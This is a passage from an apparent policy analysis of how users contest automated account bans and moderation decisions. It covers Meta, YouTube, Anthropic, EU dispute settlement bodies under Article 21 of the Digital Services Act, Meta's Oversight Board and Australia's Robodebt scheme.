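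The case did not test any of this, because the banned man did not appeal or give the Board a statement. The next case, which the Board announced on 2 December 2026, will not test it directly either. It concerns an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture. A human reviewer found the violation, and the user never appealed, according to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). Meta referred this case too, and people who say they were wrongly banned still cannot bring their cases to the Board.

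Meta could argue that it bans too many accounts for people to review the appeals, but the workload depends on how many users appeal. McConnell, a member of the Board, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts every year, and he accepts that many of these bans are legitimate. If users appeal one ban in 1,000, each billion bans produces a million appeals. At ten minutes each, that is full-time work for about 87 people. If they appeal one in 20, the work would take about 4,300 people. Meta could easily afford the smaller team and, with some difficulty, the larger one, but checking identities or reading other languages would raise both numbers.

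### YouTube and Anthropic

In November 2025 YouTube closed the channel of Enderman, a technology creator with more than 350,000 subscribers, because it had linked him to a Japanese channel. He said he had nothing to do with that channel, and YouTube later restored his. A reviewer who watched his videos would have found no reason for the ban, because the mistake was in the supposed link. Human review is of little use if the reviewer cannot see the evidence that triggered the ban.

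AI companies also ban users, and some publish the results of appeals. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported banning about 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. It received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 of the bans. Users therefore appealed about 3.6% of bans, and 3.3% of those appeals succeeded, compared with 30% of internal appeals under the Digital Services Act. The bans may have been unusually accurate, the appeals may have come mostly from spammers with no valid case, or the reviewers may have missed most of the mistakes. Putting known errors in the appeals queue would help to distinguish between these explanations.

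### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

People often miss a machine's mistakes when they see its answer first. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. These were trained specialists looking at the evidence themselves, so a moderator with a minute per case could easily do worse.

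Child welfare staff did better in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of a US hotline. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score. The staff did not know about the fault but were less likely to follow the incorrect scores. Unlike the radiologists, they had information of their own, including what the caller had told them. An appeal gives a reviewer the same advantage if the banned user can explain what happened and attach evidence.

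Reviewers do better if they think about a case before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design made them think for themselves, for example by deciding first. People liked these designs least. A company that chooses its review software by asking moderators which version they prefer may therefore pick one that makes them less careful.

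The broadest evidence is less encouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. AI has improved a great deal since those experiments, so having a person check every decision may now lower accuracy in more kinds of work. But most of the experiments measured average performance over all cases, whereas appeals are cases where somebody has already objected, often with facts the software did not have.

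### Do people find human review fairer?

*"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) describes an early experiment on account suspensions. It compared people who were given different ways to appeal an automated decision with people who had no appeal. None of the designs made the decision seem fairer or more trustworthy. Participants often used the appeal to object to the whole system, including the use of automation.

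Later studies complicate this result. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) described loan decisions to 267 people. Participants thought the procedure was fairer if the applicant could contest the decision, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), however, found that people prefer a human reviewer to an algorithmic one. People may want a human to hear their appeal, but give a company little credit for saying that one was involved.

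In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan and colleagues (2022) showed US Facebook users a set of decisions and varied who had supposedly made them. The users considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who made it. Unlike Madison Archer, none of them had lost nine years of work. Someone in her position might care much more about who reads the appeal, or might only want the account back.

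### Should there be a right to human review?

The argument for a right to human review starts from the claim that software sometimes lacks a fact that would change its decision, and the person affected can supply it. Rodney, for example, knew that hackers had taken over her account. The claim is hard to dispute, but by itself it supports only a right to submit evidence, because an AI system could also read that evidence.

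The case for human review also depends on a person catching mistakes that the software would repeat. The experiments suggest that people can do this if they have their own information and form their own view. Michigan's experience with MiDAS also suggests this. Fraud findings involving staff were wrong about half as often as those made by software alone, though the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

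The argument also depends on companies not offering good review unless the law makes them. Meta has some reason to treat users well, since businesses like the Hansons' attract the audience it sells to advertisers. But it has repeatedly restored accounts soon after a journalist asked about them. In those cases it evidently had, or could quickly get, what it needed to find the mistake. The users had lacked somebody's attention, which a legal right could entitle them to.

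The most doubtful assumption is that the right will produce careful review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies can therefore make things worse, because an agency can defend bad software by pointing to the person overseeing it, who then takes the blame when something goes wrong. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green would require them to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

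One reply is that an appeal differs from routine oversight because the reviewer, like the hotline staff, has a specific complaint to examine and perhaps new evidence. This holds only if the appeal form accepts evidence, and the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's form made submitting it difficult. Another reply is that removing the right would not stop companies from using bad software. MiDAS made most of its findings without any human involvement, and the agency still used it despite having no reviewer to blame for errors.

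Neither reply refutes Green's point about token review, and the word "solely" in Article 22 makes the problem worse. But his remedy fits the right to review quite well. A regulator could require companies to test their reviewers with known mistakes and publish the results. A company whose reviewers reversed only one in 50 wrong bans could no longer claim to offer human review.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq objects on different grounds, arguing that people may be better off with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision than with a right to a human one. This argument becomes more persuasive as AI improves, and it may well be correct for first decisions. It is weaker for appeals, where the reviewer's average accuracy matters less than whether the reviewer makes different mistakes from the original software. It is weakest for permanent bans with no further appeal, because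 the user cannot ask anyone else to correct a mistake.

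## External review of many disputes: the EU's dispute settlement bodies

A platform that rejects a user's appeal doesn't have to review the case again. In the European Union, users can take a rejected appeal to an outside dispute settlement body, and they can also go to one without appealing to the platform first.

A dispute settlement body's independence depends on who appoints and pays its reviewers, who controls the evidence, whether its rulings bind the platform, and who checks that the platform carries them out. The EU's bodies choose their own reviewers, but they depend almost entirely on the platforms for the evidence and the final result.

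### How Article 21 works

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act created the EU's system of dispute settlement bodies. National regulators certify the bodies after checking their expertise, independence and rules of procedure. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, certified Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe for five years from September 2024, according to the regulator's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies*. By September 2026 there were eleven certified bodies. The user chooses which one hears the dispute.

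The user pays nothing or a nominal fee. The platform pays the body a fee that cannot exceed the cost of the procedure, and covers the user's reasonable expenses if the user wins. CTU's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, a guide from the Czech telecoms regulator, gives the deadline for a ruling as 90 days, or 180 in complex cases. The platform must engage with the body in good faith, but rulings are not binding, and the user can still go to court.

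The bodies differ in speed. A submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2512040016*, praises User Rights in Berlin for quick decisions but complains that the Maltese and Austrian bodies leave cases open for months.

### Who pays, and for what

In 2018 and 2019 Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec had people play a laboratory game that imitated content moderation, and found that platforms decided more accurately when users could take disputes to an outside body. The body's rulings were binding, and users paid a fee that was "not negligible". The platform refunded the fee and paid the body only if the user won. According to Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, the Commission put this model into its first draft, but lawmakers made the user's fee optional and the rulings non-binding, because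 critics feared that binding rulings would privatise the courts.

Competition then led bodies to drop the fee, because a body that charges users loses them to one that doesn't. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never collected it, the Italian body dropped a €10 fee, and Hungary abolished a fee of about €10 in March 2026.

CCIA Europe's *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), a paper from a technology industry association, points out that platforms must usually pay whatever the outcome. This weakens the effect that Fiala and Husovec found. Suppose users bring 1,000 disputes that cost €100 each to settle, and the platform was wrong in 600. Under the experiment's rule, it would pay €60,000 plus the users' fees, and halving its mistakes would halve the bill. Under the current rule, it pays €100,000 whether or not it halves its mistakes, unless better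 decisions also lead to fewer complaints.

A body paid per case earns more when it handles more cases. Because users choose the body, it might attract more of them by ruling in their favour. The incentive Sullivan and colleagues describe is real, even though they write from their experience with a working group of platforms, which pay the fees. A group that includes Google, Meta and TikTok warned of abuse, rising costs and opaque fees in a paper summarised in MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025). The bodies reply that their data show no worrying pattern of abuse.

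There is little sign so far that the bodies are favouring users to attract cases. Appeals Centre Europe sided with the platform in about two-thirds of the account bans it was able to examine. Its start-up money came from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act*. That raises the suspicion that it favours Meta, but it has often ruled against Meta too. A fee that depends on the result would be more worrying. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), an Irish body that opened in September, announced that platforms would pay for "decisions found against them". If it charged only for those decisions, it would earn nothing when it agreed with a platform.

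### A year at Appeals Centre Europe

From April 2025 to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were within its remit and complete enough to process. It decided about 10,300 disputes, taking an average of 65 days for each. It upheld the platform's decision in 12% of these cases and overturned it after review in 17%. The other 72% were default decisions, in which the user won because the platform had not supplied the content within 30 days. When the centre could examine the content, it overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time.

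These are the centre's own figures. The totals also combine three very different kinds of dispute:

| | Decisions | Decided on the content | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform suspended the user's account | about 5,300 | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Platform removed the user's content | about 1,800 | about 590 | 52% |
| Platform left up content the user had reported | about 3,200 | about 2,100 | 63% |

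(The first figure is what remains after subtracting the other two kinds from the total, so it includes a few disputes about pages and groups.)

Nearly three-quarters of the decisions behind the 59% therefore concern posts that somebody wanted removed. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech and similar harms brought more than 1,000 of these cases, and they presumably select strong ones. The 59% is weak evidence about people who have lost an account.

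People with suspended accounts have used the centre heavily and got little from it. It received over 14,000 requests to review account suspensions, of which more than 5,000 were within its remit. It does not take cases about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so it would have turned away EU users in the position of Athenia Rodney or Madison Archer. For the cases it accepted, it asked the platform for the last post that had counted against the account. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases.

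### Why the evidence does not arrive

The centre's reviewers can use a link to open a reported post that is still online, but once the platform has removed a post or closed an account, only the platform has a copy. That probably explains why about a third of decisions on reported posts were defaults, compared with two-thirds for removed posts and about 97% for accounts. Figures reported by RTÉ imply that about half of the centre's decisions in its first ten months were defaults. The overall share has since risen, but the centre began accepting account suspensions only in June 2025.

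Platforms give several reasons for not sending the content, including privacy. In 2025, YouTube objected that the centre "has not put in place the privacy safeguards necessary" for sharing users' data, the Black Belt News Network reported. At that point the centre had decided only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The objection was reasonable, because a disputed comment thread contains other people's words and names. The two sides later resolved it by signing a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube sent its first content.

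Another reason is that the platform cannot find the post. TikTok often gave this answer, according to Courthouse News. The centre replies that users had supplied all the details the platforms had agreed were necessary. Both could be right if a platform's records are scattered across several systems. The simplest remedy is to put a reference number on every notice. The user would give the number to the outside body, and the platform would use it to retrieve the file. An AI agent that closes accounts could assign the number and save the evidence when it acts.

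Platforms also argue that many bans are outside Article 21 because they punish behaviour, while the article covers decisions about information that users share. The bodies' joint position paper, the ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), says this argument has excluded thousands of cases. It accepts the argument for bans imposed for spreading malware or logging in from a blocked device. It rejects the argument for impersonation bans, because impersonation usually involves a profile name and picture, and for bans that follow repeated violations, because each violation was a post.

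Some refusals are based on timing. In an example from the same paper, a user posted about a candidate's merits on 25 November, before an election on 1 December. The platform removed the post the next day, restored it on 3 December, and then refused to discuss the case because the restriction had expired. If that were a valid reason to refuse, a platform could avoid outside review by keeping its penalties short.

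Default decisions are supposed to discourage this sort of refusal. They work in US credit law because a bureau that cannot verify an entry must correct or delete it. Under Article 21, the platform may ignore a default decision in the user's favour. A platform that withholds the post still owes the body a fee, but it avoids a reasoned ruling against it and can leave the ban in place. If it does not intend to restore the account, cooperating only adds work.

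### Early settlement at User Rights

User Rights received 8,749 cases in 2025 and found 4,281 of them inadmissible. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights judged the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the cases it concluded. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software. The 84.4% reflects missing information as well as the quality of platforms' decisions. Where User Rights needed the restricted content from the platform, it made 66% of its decisions without the necessary information, and nearly all of those favored the user. User Rights rejected the platform's assessment in 72.1% of the cases that received a substantive legal review.

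Many disputes never reached a ruling. User Rights first sends the user's explanation to the platform, which can reverse its decision immediately. These early settlements closed 35.8% of completed cases. The share was above half at one platform and about 2% at another, so it depends heavily on the platform's willingness to settle. At the Slovak body, the Central European Appeals Hub, the share was 10% (16 of 165 cases).

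In early settlement, as when journalists asked Meta about a banned account, an outsider's enquiry prompts the platform to look at the case again. This is much faster than waiting for a ruling, but some platforms have then argued that no dispute remains and refused to pay for the bodies' work. The bodies insist on a fee, though some might reduce it. A reduced fee seems best, since it rewards the platform for conceding quickly. If early settlement were free, a platform could reject internal appeals carelessly and correct only the few cases that people took further.

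### When the user wins and nothing changes

Platforms carry out some of Appeals Centre Europe's rulings. Meta removed a nude picture that a Czech photographer had blurred as the rules required, then restored it in March 2026 after the centre ruled against the removal. But the centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in the three campaign groups' cases, and knows of only a handful that they implemented. It lacks consistent data on the rest of its rulings because platforms often don't report back.

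Eder and colleagues give better figures for User Rights, which measures compliance in two ways. The first is the share of cases that ended as it recommended, including those where it agreed with the platform. This was about 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta. The second is the share of cases in which users got what they asked for, which was 69% for TikTok, 53% for LinkedIn and under 7% for Meta.

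If both measures cover the same cases, the difference between them is the share in which User Rights agreed with the platform, or about 21% for TikTok. That would mean TikTok was found wrong or backed down in 79 of every 100 cases and corrected 69 of them (87%). The same calculation for Meta gives less than 8%. Some of these losses were defaults, in which the platform's original decision may have been correct. Even so, two users with equally good cases could win the same ruling but have very different chances of their platform acting on it.

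The effect on the overall correction rate is much smaller. The hypothetical deployer from earlier makes 50,000 wrong decisions and corrects 2,700 of them, or 5.4%, through internal review. Its reviewers wrongly reject another 2,000 appeals. Suppose one in ten of those users, or 200 people, goes to an outside body, which accepts 100 of the cases and rules for the user in all of them. The correction rate would rise to 5.6%.

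| | No outside body | Deployer carries out 87% of rulings | Deployer carries out 8% of rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further mistakes corrected | 0 | 87 | 8 |
| Correction rate | 5.40% | 5.57% | 5.42% |

Far fewer than one in ten contested decisions reach an outside body. These bodies examined just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, according to Stieffatre's *In Europe DSA has been used past 2 years*, while users contested 165 million decisions internally over two years.

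Individual rulings can therefore correct only a tiny share of mistakes, even when platforms obey them all. An outside body could achieve more by giving the platform a reason to make fewer mistakes. If the prospect of losing led the deployer to avoid one wrong decision in 100, it would spare 500 people. But this works only if losing costs the platform more than winning, and at present the difference is small.

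### Should the rulings bind?

*The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026), by the chief executive of Appeals Centre Europe, argues that non-binding rulings still matter because together they reveal patterns. In cases from digiQ, a Slovak group, the centre found that 84% of the posts it reviewed broke the platform's hate speech rules. Most were in Slovak and had escaped automated filters or gone unassessed. The law also lists implementing the bodies' rulings as one way very large platforms can reduce systemic risks. A regulator could use evidence of these patterns, but it doesn't help a user whose account is still closed.

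Making every ruling binding would help that user but worsen the payment problem. Users would be choosing a body that earns more by attracting them, and the platform would have to follow its orders. Regulators could avoid this by assigning cases at random among the qualified bodies.

A narrower change would make only default decisions binding, so platforms would have to restore an account unless they sent the evidence in time. If the 35% overturn rate held for the roughly 5,000 accounts in default cases, platforms would restore about 1,750 wrongly banned users but also about 3,250 who deserved the ban. The true split could be quite different, because platforms chose which files to send. They could also avoid restoring users who deserved the ban by sending the missing evidence. For dangerous accounts, a much higher fee for withholding evidence would press platforms to send it, and no account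 would be restored by default.

The bodies themselves ask only that platforms carry out each ruling unless they have a compelling reason specific to the case, such as a clear error by the body, and that they report whether they have done so. A body could also check for itself by asking the user a month later whether the account had been restored.

The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which outside researchers completed in November 2026, concludes that the system works but needs clearer law and more good-faith cooperation. The study does not assess whether the largest platforms comply. The Commission has since begun evaluating the whole Digital Services Act, including the dispute bodies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

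## A few cases that set rules for many: the Oversight Board

The EU's dispute bodies settle complaints one at a time, so each ruling helps one user at most. A body that cannot hear everyone can pick a few cases and try to apply its rulings to everyone in the same position. Such a ruling is a *precedent*, a decision that governs later cases like it. *Goldberg v. Kelly*, for example, began with 20 welfare recipients and changed the procedure for welfare agencies across the United States. *Case selection*, the choice of which complaints to hear, matters as much as the rulings, because a body that picks very unusual cases will write rules that hardly anyone needs.

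Meta's Oversight Board has made the largest-scale attempt to use a few cases to set rules for many. Its 21 members include academics and former journalists, and it has accepted cases since October 2020.

### From appeal to ruling

Users who have been through Meta's appeals process can ask the Board to restore their post or to take down somebody else's. Meta can also refer cases. The Board's staff draw up a longlist, a committee of members votes on a shortlist, and Meta's lawyers check whether the Board may legally hear each case. The committee then chooses which cases to hear. A panel with at least one member from the region concerned invites public comments, questions Meta, and decides each case.

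The Oversight Board takes up few of the cases it receives. Users submitted 142,759 in the first three months of 2023, according to the Board's *Q1 2023 transparency report*. Staff longlisted 47, the committee shortlisted 27, and the Board took up four, including one that only Meta had submitted.

Meta reviews its own decision once a case is on the shortlist, much as platforms do in early settlement at User Rights. In 17 of those 27 cases (63%), it concluded that its decision was wrong. The 63% is not Meta's overall error rate, because the Board deliberately looks for difficult cases.

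Meta must carry out a ruling within seven days. In one quarter, the Board published four rulings and overturned Meta in three. The four took 140 days on average, against a target of 90. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report*, the Board received 558,235 cases that year and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 cases. Of the 65 decisions, 31 were *summary decisions*, short rulings on cases in which Meta had reversed itself after the Board picked them.

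At ten minutes each, about 48 full-time reviewers could have read all 558,235 appeals to the Board in a year, so the number of cases alone does not force it to be so selective. But reviewing every case would have helped only people who appealed to the Board, while a precedent can also help people who never appealed at all. Most people don't get as far as the Board. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than 7 million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules.

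To spread the effect of a ruling, the Board attaches recommendations, such as rewriting a rule or retraining the software that enforces it. Meta must reply publicly within 60 days but may reject the recommendations. The Board also writes policy advisory opinions, which answer general questions from Meta and don't bind it either.

### Who pays, and who sets the limits

Meta gave the Board $130 million at the start and $150 million in 2022, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. It added $30 million in 2024 and $13 million in 2026. Members serve fixed terms, and the money goes into an irrevocable trust, so Meta cannot take it back after a ruling it dislikes. But Meta decides whether to pay the next instalment, and the last two were much smaller than the first two.

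Meta also controls what the Board may review. At first, the Board could review only posts Meta had removed. It can now also review posts Meta left up and content on Threads. A pilot also lets it review whole accounts, and produced its June 2026 ruling on a banned account.

The Board gets much better answers from Meta than the EU's dispute bodies do. Of the 56 questions it asked about the four rulings in early 2023, Meta answered 53 fully. The three partial answers all concerned a case about Iran, and one was about how accurately Meta enforced its rule on threats in Farsi. That accuracy figure was probably the most useful one for estimating how many other people had the same problem.

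### What "75% implemented" means

The Board has made more than 300 recommendations since 2021. In its 2024 report, it said that 74% of them were "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". By December 2025, in the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, this had become a statement that Meta "has implemented 75%". The breakdown in the 2024 report gives a more modest picture:

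| Status in August 2025 | Recommendations | Share of 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence shows that Meta did it | 60 | 19% |
| Published evidence shows that Meta did part of it | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done it or already did it, without published evidence | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined, left out or reframed it | 72 | 23% |

(The rows add up to 315, and the first four come to 77%, slightly more than the Board's headline figure.)

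The Board can confirm that Meta has at least partly acted on about a third of its recommendations, and it deserves credit for checking. In its first year, it only noted whether Meta had agreed, according to *Burden of Proof*, in which Shiffman, Miller and colleagues describe their work on the Board's data team. The Board then hired staff to ask for proof.

"Progress reported" means that Meta has promised to do something but has published nothing that would let the Board confirm it. Meta keeps its own list, with looser labels. In its update for the second half of 2025, it marked 49 recommendations as in progress and 17 as long term. In one of the 49, the Board asked Meta to compare Community Notes, corrections written by users, with professional fact-checking. Meta was still assessing whether it could do this.

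Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* explains that "complete" can also mean partly done. In one case, the Board had asked Meta to make sure its new research tool was an adequate replacement for CrowdTangle, which let outsiders search public posts. The Board wanted a survey in which at least 75% of researchers said they could continue their work. Meta marked the recommendation complete, citing user feedback and a published log of changes to the tool, but no survey.

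### The Iranian protest slogan

The best-known measured effect of a ruling comes from a case that began in July 2022, over a cartoon of Iran's Supreme Leader that a Facebook user had posted with the slogan "marg bar Khamenei". The slogan literally means "death to Khamenei", but protesters use it to mean "down with Khamenei". Meta removed the post as a threat. In January 2023 the Board overturned the removal and recommended that Meta allow the slogan in the context of the protests, reverse the penalties it had imposed, and disclose how many posts it restored.

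Meta said it had done this but gave the Board no evidence, so the Board's staff looked for some in CrowdTangle. A consultancy had collected public posts containing the slogan from 17 July to 17 October 2022. After Meta changed its guidance, the staff searched the same three months again. They assumed that Meta had removed and then restored any post that appeared only in the second search. They found a statistically significant 29% increase on Instagram and no significant change on Facebook, where the case had started.

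The 29% is therefore an estimate of how many old posts came back, not of how much more Iranians used the slogan, and it rests on very few posts. The first search found 94 Instagram posts and the second found 102, an increase of 9%. The staff then dropped ten posts from accounts that had disappeared by the second search, since they could not tell why these were missing. That leaves 84 posts in the first search and an increase of 21%. The Board does not show how it got from these counts to 29%.

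Excluding the missing accounts also inflates the result, because posts that appeared are credited to Meta while posts that vanished with their accounts are not counted. The Board acknowledged that it could not confidently attribute the whole increase to restored posts, and that CrowdTangle covered only public content. The result is still decent evidence that Meta restored some posts. The 18 Instagram posts that seemed to have come back had drawn a total of 111,000 interactions. But nobody outside Meta knows how many posts it had wrongly removed, so the share it corrected could be 5% or 90%.

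Meta presumably has the real number, yet Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests* (2025) cites the Board's estimate instead.

A later measurement used more data but a weaker comparison. Meta had been removing posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", to refer to anyone on its list of dangerous people, and this led to more removals than any other single word. After Meta took the Board's advice and relaxed the rule, widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5%. The Board compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, so news events could explain some or all of the rise.

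### Can a few rulings correct millions of decisions?

A ruling that sets a precedent can prevent more mistakes than many rulings that each settle one case, even on cautious assumptions. Suppose that 10,000 of the invented deployer's 50,000 wrong decisions come from one badly written rule, and an outside body recommends changing it. Suppose also that the chance of the deployer doing so is one in three, about the share of the Board's recommendations with verified results. If the software then identifies half of the similar cases, this one ruling prevents about 1,700 mistakes on average in the next million decisions. In the earlier example, 100 rulings by the outside body corrected at most 87 mistakes.

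This only works for mistakes that come from a rule somebody can state. And each of the steps in the calculation can fail.

**The new rule has to reach the software or the people who apply it.** Meta improved its software after a ruling about a Brazilian post on breast cancer symptoms, which the software had removed as nudity. Over 30 days in 2023, Meta sent 2,500 posts to human reviewers that it would previously have removed automatically. The Board asked how many breast cancer posts Meta was still removing, but Meta did not provide a total, so the 2,500 could be most of the problem or a small part of it.

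Changing software also takes longer than changing text. Shiffman and colleagues found in December 2023 that recommendations about enforcement made up 29% of those Meta had verifiably carried out, but 47% of those in progress. Recommendations about the wording of Meta's rules made up 51% and 28%, respectively. An AI agent that takes written instructions could receive a new rule the same day, which would remove much of this delay. The deployer would still have to test whether the agent applied the rule correctly.

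**The software or the reviewer has to recognise similar cases.** This is easy with exact copies. Meta keeps banks of forbidden images and automatically removes every match. When a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, the software removed it wherever it appeared. Deleting that one entry would stop all those removals. After the Board's ruling, Meta began watching for entries that produce a spike in mistakes.

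Matching posts by meaning is much harder. In 2021 the Board restored a picture about the unmarked graves of Indigenous children in Canada, which a reviewer had removed after Meta's software flagged it as hate speech. The Board asked Meta to measure how accurately it handled art and posts about human rights abuses. Meta replied that it had no sample of such posts, and that its experts would have to label them by hand. Thirteen months later it gave the Board a figure for its hate speech enforcement as a whole, which it described as "consistently very high", and other Indigenous artists may be no better protected than before the decision.

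On 17 October 2026, the "No Kings" movement's Instagram account went offline for about 90 minutes while the movement was holding protests against President Trump across the United States. Legum (2026) reports in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* that the organisers could not post again until after 5 p.m. Meta called it an error and said that posting very frequently can trigger its automated systems.

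Three days later the Oversight Board (2026) complained that it had repeatedly warned Meta about suppressing political speech before elections, and cited the Iranian ruling among others. If Meta's explanation is right, the software was counting posts and ignoring their content, so a precedent about the meaning of slogans could not have helped, even though a lawyer would find the cases plainly alike. Cross-check, Meta's programme of extra human review for important accounts, was a more relevant safeguard. The Board, which had once made 32 recommendations on the programme, asked why the "No Kings" accounts were not in it.

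**The Board's influence depends on Meta complying even when that takes real work.** By the Board's account, Meta has kept its promise to honour rulings on individual posts, but restoring one post takes almost no effort. Meta has also adopted some recommendations that took real work. Since early 2025, one of these has let people who break a less serious rule for the first time avoid a penalty by completing a short course. In three months nearly 3 million users started the course and more than 80% finished, so about 2.4 million avoided a penalty. This is the strongest evidence that the Board can affect millions of people. The course is closer to recourse than to contestation, however, because users who take it accept that their post broke the rules, and anyone who disagrees still has to appeal.

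The record is worse where the Board's advice conflicts with what Meta's leadership wants. In 2022 Meta asked the Board for advice on content about Russia's war in Ukraine, then withdrew the request, citing the safety of its staff. Platformer's *How Facebook undercut the Oversight Board* pointed out that Russia had been threatening platform employees well before Meta made the request.

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's professional fact-checking programme in the United States. The Board can comment on such decisions but has no power to stop them. Three months later it said that Meta had decided "hastily", and recommended that Meta study how well the replacement, Community Notes, worked. Meta later asked the Board for advice on taking Community Notes abroad. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026)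 reported that Meta was testing them in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement for fact-checking there, despite the Board's warnings.

### Critics and defenders

Jan Penfrat of EDRi told the news agency AFP that moderation on Meta's platforms has "rather gotten worse" since the Board began. He said effective oversight would have to be much bigger and faster and have the power to change Meta's systems, according to Dawn. He is surely right about speed, because a ruling that takes 140 days comes too late to help a protest that lasts an afternoon. His claim that moderation has gotten worse is harder to assess, because nobody knows how it would have developed without the Board.

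A more serious worry is that the Board makes Meta's power look accountable while leaving it intact. Douek (2024) points to this danger in her title, *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, though she credits the Board with meaningful independence and real reforms. The danger grows when the Board describes promises as implementation.

The Board's defenders can reply that the alternative is a group of executives deciding in private. The Board's own *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* stresses that Meta could not fire its members over rulings it disliked. The Board has also obtained information that users and journalists could not get. When it examined cross-check, Meta admitted that "a lack of governance" had let some prominent users escape enforcement, and then cut the time to resolve most queued cases by 96%. No other large platform has submitted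 to anything similar, so abolishing the Board would probably leave users worse off.

Both sides would learn more if Meta had to publish results. The Board now states in each recommendation what evidence would show that Meta had carried it out. If Meta were required only to disclose that evidence, it could still refuse to change a rule, so the Board would not be taking over its policies. But after claiming to have allowed the Iranian slogan, Meta would have had to say how many posts it restored, and the Board would not have had to infer this from 102 Instagram posts.

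## Correcting the system as well as the case

In the Iranian case, the Oversight Board asked Meta to allow the slogan from then on and to reverse the penalties it had already imposed. Correcting the whole system requires both steps, because a precedent doesn't change earlier decisions unless somebody reopens them.

An *audit* measures how many decisions are wrong but changes none of them. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) points out that New York City's bias audits established whether companies had followed the procedure and left any remedy to others. A *class action* lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. It can win money for all of them, but somebody has to bring it, and it usually takes years.

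Letting a few cases decide many others can also be unfair. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) describes an arbitration scheme that a court found unconscionable. The rulings in three cases governed all the remaining claims, although the other claimants had no notice of those cases and no part in them. That objection is weak when a deployer reopens cases to give people something back. But if reopening a case could leave someone worse off, that person would need notice and a chance to respond first.

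### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when successful appeals don't lead to system-wide correction. The government had long compared the earnings that welfare recipients declared with their tax records. Staff picked the files with the largest discrepancies and reviewed them by hand, often asking the employer for details. Kyrou (2024), the judge who then headed the federal appeals tribunal, describes this manual review in the speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. From 2015, software took over most of the work.

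The software used *income averaging*. It took the pay an employer had reported to the tax office for a period, spread it evenly over the fortnights in that period, and compared the result with what the person had declared. The person then had to explain any difference. If they did not reply, or the department found the explanation unsatisfactory, it assumed an overpayment and demanded the money back, plus a 10% "recovery fee".

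In an example with invented figures, a student earns $13,000 in 13 fortnights of full-time work, then claims a benefit while she studies for 13 fortnights with no earnings. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. She declares everything correctly and receives the full benefit. The software spreads her pay over all 26 fortnights, which gives $500 in each, and calculates that the department overpaid her by $200 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. She gets a bill for $2,600 plus a fee of $260, although she owes nothing. To prove it, she has to find payslips from a job she may have left years ago.

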